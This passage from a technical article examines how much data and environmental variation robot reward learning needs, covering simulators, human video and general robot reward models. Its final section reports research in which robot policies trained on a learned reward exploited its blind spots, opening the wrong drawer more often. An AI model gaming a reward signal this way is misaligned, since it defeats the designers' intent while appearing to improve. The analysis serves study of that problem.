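Companies in China now recruit people for this kind of work at about 20 yuan an hour, according to The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. The gripper determines its position from camera images, so it can lose track of where it is in front of a blank wall or when a drawer fills the view. The Tsinghua team avoided tasks with drawers for this reason. The recordings reflect the dynamics of a human arm, which a reward-learning method would have to model.

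### What policy data can offer a learner of rewards

Policies improve more from demonstrations in new places than from repeated demonstrations in the same places. In the Tsinghua experiments, performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per place, whether the policy learned from 8, 16 or 32 places. Khazatsky and colleagues compared two sets of 7,362 demonstrations each, one from 20 scenes and the other from across the whole dataset. Adding the more varied set to the training data gave better results in tests with unfamiliar objects or other changes.

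Black and colleagues varied the number of locations in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. That result depended on other training data, including recordings from other robots and images from the web, without which the model did much worse.

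In these results, as in the theory of reward identification, more demonstrations in one environment eventually stop helping, but for a different reason. A policy trained only on white tables may fail at a brown one, so a new table counts as a new environment. The Tsinghua team's definition of an environment also includes lighting, backgrounds and nearby objects. Under DROID's stricter definition, a new tablecloth or a rearrangement of objects doesn't make a new scene, but every scene has the same model of arm. The numbers 32, 104 and 564 are therefore little help in estimating how many environments a reward learner would need.

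The way laboratories standardise and clean their data can also remove information that a reward learner needs. The Tsinghua team advises collectors to standardise how they perform a task and how long they take. This makes a policy easier to train, but an entropy-regularised model infers the strength of a preference from how often the demonstrator chooses the alternatives. If demonstrators avoid the alternatives because they were told to, the model will infer a strong preference even though they were only following instructions. AgiBot World's team found that long pauses in the recordings made their robot hesitate, so they deleted idle frames. Those frames might have led a reward learner to infer a preference for standing still, but deleting them would also hide a deliberate wait for a pan to cool.

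Operators in these programmes follow a task list. A trainer paid to fold shirts all day demonstrates the folding method set by the protocol, and perhaps nothing about how they fold shirts at home. This is fine if the designer wants a reward that reflects the protocol, but learning a household's preferences would require demonstrations from the people who live there.

The equipment, the experience of set-up and the records of how objects move do carry over. Researchers already use some of the data to train rewards of another kind. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model that learns by comparing trajectories, using data that includes 34,098 recordings from AgiBot World. For one set of simulated household tasks, *Robometer* produces failures by replaying good demonstrations with random noise added to every action. Such a model can learn to tell a better attempt from a worse one without assuming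 that an operator's choices reveal a reward. The rank condition doesn't apply to it, and its success at telling attempts apart is not evidence that it has identified the operator's own reward.

### Fewer environments or more demonstrations

Suppose a laboratory uses K environments and records n demonstrations in each. If preparing an environment costs s and a demonstration costs c, the total is

K(s + nc).

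This calculation compares a bench, where the laboratory swaps weights, with a set of real homes. A demonstration takes two minutes in both, as in Shijingshan, and all the other figures are illustrative. On the bench, swapping and weighing the objects takes 10 minutes and the operator then practises for an hour, so s is 70 minutes. A home needs eight hours of staff time for travel, set-up, calibration and measurement, plus the hour of practice, so s is 540 minutes. The table shows three ways to collect 200 demonstrations.

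| Plan | Bench | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 environments, 100 demonstrations each | 9 hours | 25 hours |
| 5 environments, 40 demonstrations each | 12.5 hours | 52 hours |
| 20 environments, 10 demonstrations each | 30 hours | 187 hours |

Adding one more home costs as much as collecting 270 more demonstrations, and adding one more set of weights costs as much as collecting 35. Most of the cost of changing the weights is the operator's practice, which Villin and colleagues leave out when they argue that reconfiguration is cheap.

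The cheapest plan isn't necessarily the most accurate, because some errors don't shrink with more demonstrations in the same place. The laboratory may have mismeasured the friction of one floor, or the operator may have kept a bad habit in one kitchen. Call the average squared error from such causes B, and let W/n be the error from having only n demonstrations. If each environment is enough to estimate a restricted reward, and the errors are independent between environments, averaging the K estimates leaves an error of (B + W/n)/K. For a given budget, this is smallest when

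n = √(Ws/(Bc)).

This is the standard formula for surveys that sample towns and then households within each town. With W = 25B (also illustrative), the laboratory should record about 30 demonstrations per set of weights and 82 per home. Environments that take more time to add justify more demonstrations each, but only in proportion to the square root of that time. To reduce the error to a tenth of B, the laboratory could record 84 demonstrations in each of 13 homes, which takes 153 hours. With only 30 per home, it would need 19 homes and 190 hours.

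This applies only if the environments determine the reward. Collecting 1,000 demonstrations in one home takes 42 hours and isn't enough to determine an unrestricted reward. Collecting 100 in each of two homes takes 25 hours and can be enough, if the homes satisfy the rank condition. Two identical flats in the same block would take just as long as two different ones, but the second flat wouldn't help determine the reward.

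It is also better to buy a heavier weight than to collect the extra demonstrations that a small difference between environments requires. Suppose 50 demonstrations per environment are enough with weights of 1 and 2 kilograms, so that the bench takes under six hours. With weights of 1 and 1.05 kilograms, the effect of a push changes by about a tenth as much. An error in the estimated policies then distorts the inferred reward about ten times as much. Cutting that error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations, so the laboratory would need about 5,000 per environment and 336 hours.

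Trying more weights on the bench also cannot show whether people mind scratches on the floor or a robot that clatters at night. To find out, the laboratory needs homes where these things happen.

Combining the two kinds of variation saves time. Once the robot is in a home, adding another set of weights takes 70 minutes, whereas adding another home takes 540. Collecting 50 demonstrations for every combination takes 27 hours with two homes and two sets of weights in each, compared with 43 hours with four homes and one set in each. DROID's software already prompts operators to make small changes during a visit, such as nudging the robot's base or adding and removing objects. For learning a reward, the prompts would also have to include changes in weight or friction, and the laboratory would have to record exactly what changed.

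### Robots that meet new environments as they work

A vehicle that drives cross-country reaches new terrain without anyone having to build it. Khazatsky and colleagues note that researchers collect data in uncontrolled environments more often for navigation and driving than for handling objects, and that policies trained on such data can work in new places. For such a vehicle, s in the cost formula is close to zero, so the best plan is to record a little data everywhere it goes.

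A long drive technically takes place in one large environment. It still helps with learning the reward if the reward depends on a few features, such as track, mud and slope, because each new field arranges those features differently and so provides another test of the same weights. If every spot on the map had its own unrelated reward, driving further would only add unknowns.

Suppose a driver always takes the better route. At one field, the driver takes a 300-metre track to avoid crossing 100 metres of mud, so a metre of mud is at least three times as bad as a metre of track. At the next field, the track is 500 metres long and the driver crosses 100 metres of mud instead, so mud is at most five times as bad. The two fields bound the ratio between 3 and 5 without anyone having to alter the terrain.

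The learner still doesn't know why the driver avoids mud. If the vehicle travels at 20 kilometres an hour on the track and 5 in the mud, the lost time alone could explain a ratio of 4. After a hard frost, the vehicle might cross the same field at 20 kilometres an hour. A driver who wanted to save time will now cross it, while one who dislikes driving on that ground for another reason may still go round. The frost changes the dynamics at no expense, and researchers can measure the change from the vehicle's speed records.

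Robots that work in customers' homes could collect varied demonstrations in a similar way. According to Emirates247, the American company 1X Technologies wants to place robots in homes and have people partly control them remotely while the robots learn. Customers would supply the rooms, but they would also decide which rooms the robot enters and what it does. Neither customers nor drivers would choose environments for what a learner could discover there. A driver avoids the worst ground, for example, so the vehicle has no record of its speed in a bog unless someone drives into one.

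## Whether simulation, human video and shared data can replace built environments

Simulators, videos of people at work and other laboratories' datasets all cost far less than building a second kitchen. A simulator also lets a driver enter a bog where they would never risk a real vehicle. But these sources help identify a reward only if they show someone pursuing the same reward under different dynamics, the learner knows those dynamics, and the person has adapted to them.

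### Demonstrating in a simulator

The requirement about dynamics is easier to meet in a simulator than in any real room, because the programmer chooses the dynamics. Swapping the two buttons takes a line of code, and the learner can read off the new transition probabilities instead of estimating them from millions of moves. The programmer can also create environments that can't be built physically, such as the gambles with exact probabilities that Amin and Singh's method needs.

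Learning a reward doesn't require a realistic simulator. Suppose a person pushes a simulated pan that is impossibly light, and has practised enough to know how it moves. Their choices depend on their reward and the simulated dynamics. The learner uses the same dynamics to infer the reward, so the error in the pan's weight doesn't distort it. The real pan's weight matters only when a robot plans with that reward in a real kitchen. Copying the person's pushes directly does require realism, because they work on the real pan only if the simulated one behaves like it.

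It is harder to ensure that the person wants the same things in the simulator as in the real world. Suppose someone cares only half as much about being in B when B is a picture on a screen. If the learner combines real demonstrations from before the swap with simulated ones from after it, it infers a reward of 0.75 for being in B and a false bonus of 0.125 for the buttons that used to lead there. If both sets come from the simulator, it infers a reward of 0.5 and no bonus, which halves the whole reward but leaves the best policy unchanged. A laboratory should therefore vary the wiring within the simulator rather than use the simulator as the second environment.

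This works only if the person cares less about everything in the simulator by the same proportion. Someone may still want to finish quickly but not worry about breaking a simulated glass. Their demonstrations will then show the wrong trade-off between speed and care in every version of the simulator.

The simulated states must also include everything the person cares about in the real room, such as scratches and noise.

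Simulation also saves little time compared with a real bench. Changing a number might take one minute instead of the 10 allowed for swapping weights on the bench, but the operator still has to practise for an hour. Collecting ten demonstrations in each of 20 environments would take 27 hours instead of 30. The saving is large compared with real homes, which took 187 hours, but someone first has to build the simulated home.

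### Interpreting real demonstrations with an inaccurate simulator

When a learner uses a simulator to interpret demonstrations from the real world, the simulator's errors can distort the inferred reward. The learner calculates the reward for an action partly from the expected value of the next state. If the simulator assigns the wrong probabilities to the possible next states, the learner can misjudge the reward even if it has the value of every state right. The error equals the discount factor times the mistake in the expected value. It is zero if the possible next states are equally good, but can be large if their values differ greatly, as when a pushed object could stay on the table or fall to the floor.

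Suppose each button in the real room has the other's effect once in ten presses, and the learner doesn't know this. The demonstrator presses towards B 60 per cent of the time in the real room, and 62 per cent in a simulator where the buttons are swapped and always work. The learner infers a reward of 0.9 for being in B and a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the buttons that lead there in the real room, because it mistakes the wiring fault for a slight dislike of those buttons.

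Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, derived a limit on the damage for a common IRL method. The learner sees how often the demonstrator is in each state, but not their actions. It looks for a state-only reward under which an entropy-regularised agent would visit the states equally often in the learner's own environment. If the demonstrator acted under different dynamics, the resulting policy's value in the learner's environment differs from what it would have been without the mismatch by at most

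γRd/(1 − γ)².

Here R is the size of the largest reward and d measures the mismatch. For each state and action, the differences between the two sets of transition probabilities are added up, and d is the largest of these totals.

Viano and colleagues suggest using this bound to decide how accurate a learned simulator has to be. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, every policy has a value between −10 and 10, so the loss can't exceed 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the simulator may misplace at most about 0.6 per cent of the probability of any move's outcomes. Beyond 11 per cent, the bound is above 20 and guarantees nothing. The bound also doesn't account for how far off a prediction is, so in a simulator without randomness, a mug that slides one square too far counts as the largest possible error.

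Their three-state example shows how such a loss arises. From the start, action 1 leads to a state worth 1 per step and action 2 to a state worth −1, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. In the demonstrator's environment, action 1 leads to the bad state one time in ten. In the learner's simulator it never does, so the only available explanation for the demonstrator's visits to the bad state is that it sometimes chose action 2. The learner's own policy therefore takes action 2 one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, this reduces its return by 1.8 from a possible 9. The bound would allow a loss of 18, so it can be far too pessimistic.

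Viano and colleagues' remedy is an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent with control one time in ten explains all the accidents, so the learner always chooses action 1 and loses nothing. They also tested the method on grids where up to 20 per cent of the demonstrator's moves ended in a random square. The standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the best of four opponent strengths stayed closer to the ideal policy. When there was little mismatch, the opponent sometimes made the learner too cautious, so the designer needs a rough idea of how wrong the simulator is.

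Viano and colleagues point out that a learner could fit a reward in each of several candidate simulators, reproduce the demonstrator's state visits in all of them, and still not know which reward was right.

### Generated scenes and learned simulators

*SimFoundry* (2026) describes a system that turns a video of a room into a simulation, then generates variations of the objects, the scene and the task. Policies trained only in these simulations worked on real robots. Adding object variations raised their average real-world success by 17 per cent, scene variations by 21 per cent and task variations by 40 per cent. Success in simulation also closely predicted success on real robots, with an average correlation of 0.91 across seven tasks and five kinds of policy.

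This is good evidence that generated scenes are accurate enough to train policies. But the variations don't change what each object can be used for, so a programmer would still have to add the changes in dynamics that a reward learner needs.

There is less real-robot evidence for some other systems. *TabletopGen* (2025) builds a simulated table from a photograph and tests transfer by having a real arm replay one planned pick-and-place movement. *ZeroBot* (2026) uses no demonstrations. It generates a simulation of an unfamiliar object, trains a policy in minutes and uses it directly on the real robot. But the user has to supply the goal position, which is the kind of information IRL is meant to find.

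A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the camera will see after each action, so a person can control a robot inside it as in a video game. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained such models for six real tasks. Each model needed about 600 recordings of undirected play with the robot, which took one person around six hours to collect.

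They then compared policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the world model with policies trained on 100 from the original environment, using four real tasks and one simulated task. A diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, averaged 87.9 per cent of the maximum score with data from the world model and 90.3 per cent with original data. The gap was wider for π0.5, the household-robot model, which averaged 73.1 per cent with data from the world model and 88.8 per cent with original data. Each result for a real task comes from ten trials.

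The world model learned from the six hours of play imitates the dynamics of the room where the play took place, so its demonstrations give a reward learner, at best, the same equations as demonstrations in that room. To get a world model with a heavier mug, the laboratory would have to buy the mug and play with it for another six hours, even though the mug alone would already provide the second environment.

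In *RynnWorld-Teleop*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generate video of a robot at work from a single image and an operator's hand movements. They report that adding this data to real datasets consistently improves policies. A laboratory could start from a photograph of any kitchen, but nobody has chosen or measured the dynamics in the generated video. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), the benefits of learned simulators depend on whether they preserve the causal effects of the robot's actions.

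Another survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), warns that a model trained only on successful demonstrations may not capture how failure and recovery happen. This matters especially for learning rewards, because people reveal their preferences by what they avoid. If no mug ever fell in the training data, the model may predict that a mug on the edge of the table will stay there. A reward learner that relied on this model would see a person move the mug to the middle and infer that they prefer it there, not that they want to keep it from falling.

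A heavy box looks the same as a light one, so an operator working only from images may not adapt to its weight. *HapticWorld* (2026) addresses this by predicting the robot's joint torques along with each image and passing them to the operator. It too needs play data from a real robot first.

### Video of people and hand-held grippers

People filmed in their own kitchens are pursuing their normal goals, and they have had years to adapt to how things move there. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that videos of people are far more abundant than robot demonstrations, but that differences in contacts, joints and feasible actions make it hard to transfer what the videos show to a robot. A video doesn't directly show how hard the person pushed or how heavy the pan was.

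A hand-held gripper records its own path, which gives the learner more information about the actions than video does. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) points out that this approach assumes the person and the robot share the same observations and actions. This assumption is more plausible for the gripper's position than for the effort needed to move it. A person can use their whole body to lift a full kettle, but a robot with a weaker arm may be unable to follow the same path.

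Software can make human video look more like robot video. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) replaces a person's hands with robot hands in an image and generates video from the result. This changes how the hands look, but the person was still responding to the dynamics of a human arm. The model also needs demonstrations from the target robot before it can generate data for that robot.

A person using their hands and the same person controlling a robot face different dynamics in the same kitchen, so demonstrations from both could in principle help the learner identify the reward. But the learner could combine them only by restricting the reward to what happens to the objects, and with that restriction, demonstrations from one body may already be enough.

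Cross-embodiment reward learning aims to learn a reward from videos of some bodies and use it to train another. *XIRL* (2021) does this by matching corresponding moments in different videos. A network turns each frame into a list of numbers. For a given frame, the method finds the most similar frame in a second video, then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. Training adjusts the network until the second search returns the original frame. Frames from the same stage of a task then get similar numbers, whether a hand or a gripper performs it.

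The reward is the negative distance between the numbers representing the current frame and those representing the goal. A simulated robot trained with this reward, which was learned from real videos of people, needed less practice than one trained with the best earlier methods. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* extends the approach to more varied videos by representing the objects and how they interact.

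These results depend on good demonstrations. Mattson and Aribandi (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, found that earlier methods struggled to learn rewards that generalise when some demonstrations were poor, and that human feedback helped.

Distance to the goal is another restricted reward. It is based on the assumption that the demonstrator cares about reaching the final scene, and it leaves out their reasons for taking a particular route. If someone carries a full cup slowly around a laptop to a table, the detour counts as progress towards the table, and the laptop may not affect the reward.

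### Reward models for many robots

Several groups have trained general reward models for robots. These vision-language models score how well the robot in a video carries out a written instruction.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on 45,072 pairs of recordings and scores from many kinds of robot. The models score the end of each attempt from 1, for no progress, to 5, for perfect completion. Most of the original recordings showed successes, so the researchers created failures. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to putting it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. When the smaller model was trained without the created failures, its average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

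*Robometer* used more than a million trajectories from 21 robot bodies, together with videos of people. In a successful recording, the training target for each frame is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so the task counts as half done halfway through. *Robometer* also compares trajectories, including failed attempts.

RoboReward's test used new task descriptions, but its recordings came from the same collections as the training data. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models, but its error on one two-armed robot was 1.39. *Robometer* used a stricter test of 976 new recordings from three institutions, covering six robot bodies, three of them absent from its training data. On a scale from −1 to 1, its ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model.

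A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress was almost as good as the full model at tracking progress in successful videos, but its ranking score was only 0.31. This suggests that tracking a successful attempt is much easier than recognising a bad one.

A general vision-language model can outperform specially trained ones. *D&A* (2026) prompts a general model to describe a video and assess it in separate steps. On the paper's own benchmark of unfamiliar scenes and instructions, this method scored 0.67, while the specially trained Robometer and RoboReward scored 0.56 and 0.43.

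Both reward models improved policies on real robots. The first two tasks in the table come from Lee and colleagues and the last two from *Robometer*. Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer | With human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | Not tested | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Not tested | 90% |
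| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% | Not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% | Not tested |

The robots were learning tasks in settings that were not in the reward models' training data, and the one-stage task took at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer. Lee and colleagues compared their model with human scores in two tasks, and the human scores worked better in both.

### Progress towards a task and the demonstrator's reward

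A progress model estimates how far along a task is, which is closer to a value function than to a reward. Unlike IRL, it doesn't infer why the demonstrator chose some actions over others.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the task is finished and doesn't discount the future. At step t of a demonstration that lasts T steps, it has T − t steps left, so its value is −(T − t). Dividing by T and adding 1 gives t/T, which is Robometer's training target. The target is therefore the value function for a reward that only penalizes time, rescaled for each video.

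Demonstrations in one environment do not determine the value function, which here comes from an assumption about what the demonstrator wants. The value function also depends on the dynamics. A weak robot may be further from finishing a task than a strong one in the same scene, so a score that is accurate for one may be wrong for the other.

The effect of a progress score also depends on how the designer turns it into a reward. Let p(s) be the progress in state s. If the agent receives γp(s′) − p(s) at each step, the reward is pure potential shaping, and over an endless task every policy is equally good. If it receives p(s) instead, it tries to reach high-scoring states soon and stay there. Robometer's published recipe combines the progress score with a penalty at each step and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6.

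### Whether scale makes identification unnecessary

When someone can tell a robot to open a drawer, there is little hidden reward to infer. A model trained on a million trajectories can often judge whether the drawer is open, even in a kitchen it has never seen. The real robots improved without anyone checking a rank condition. General knowledge may also supply preferences, such as people's dislike of broken glass, that would otherwise take many environments to infer.

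Scale may even remove the need for a learned reward. *OmniAct* (2026) trains one policy for many robot bodies, and in simulation the policy succeeded in 63.0 per cent of episodes with bodies that were not in its training data. On the types of task given to both models, OmniAct succeeded in 64.7 per cent of episodes and the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra in 41.1 per cent.

The case against relying on scale is that a policy can exploit any distinction the reward model fails to make. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer openings.

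They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The usual checks would have missed the problem. When comparing a success and a failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance.

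Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. An outcome's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer 17 per cent of the time (score 0.8), the wrong one 14 per cent (score 0.75) and neither 69 per cent (score 0.1). With β = 0.5, the probability of opening the right drawer rises to 36 per cent and the wrong one to 27 per cent. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more likely, despite scoring lower than opening the right one, because it scores much higher than opening neither.

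This rule predicts problems before training starts. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead the robot to learn to stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which it did so rose from 20 to 69 per cent. Their correction rescores each attempt using images in which every object the instruction doesn't mention is back in its original place. This requires no human labels, but it does require a way to produce those images.

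Other tests found different weaknesses. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested models on 35 tasks and found that those that estimated forward progress well could still respond poorly when a robot undid its work. The models also had trouble recognising a successful recovery. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can produce contradictory rewards for the same trajectory. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy's predicted reward kept rising during training although the policy never completed the task.

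Most of these are errors of perception or language, not cases of the ambiguity in the identification theorems. A video shows which drawer is open, so better training could correct that mistake without any change in dynamics. It is less clear that better training on the same kind of data would reveal preferences that depend on weight or force. *Robometer* acknowledges that its model has no direct access to contact forces, and RoboValue's changed environments differ in appearance, lighting and clutter.

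The case for scale is therefore strongest when an instruction specifies everything that matters, which "clear the table" does not. Someone who carries the glasses to the sink one at a time may be afraid of breaking them, or may have only one free hand. A reward model can predict the likelier reason from what other people usually want, but giving this person a tray would change the dynamics and help to show which reason is correct.
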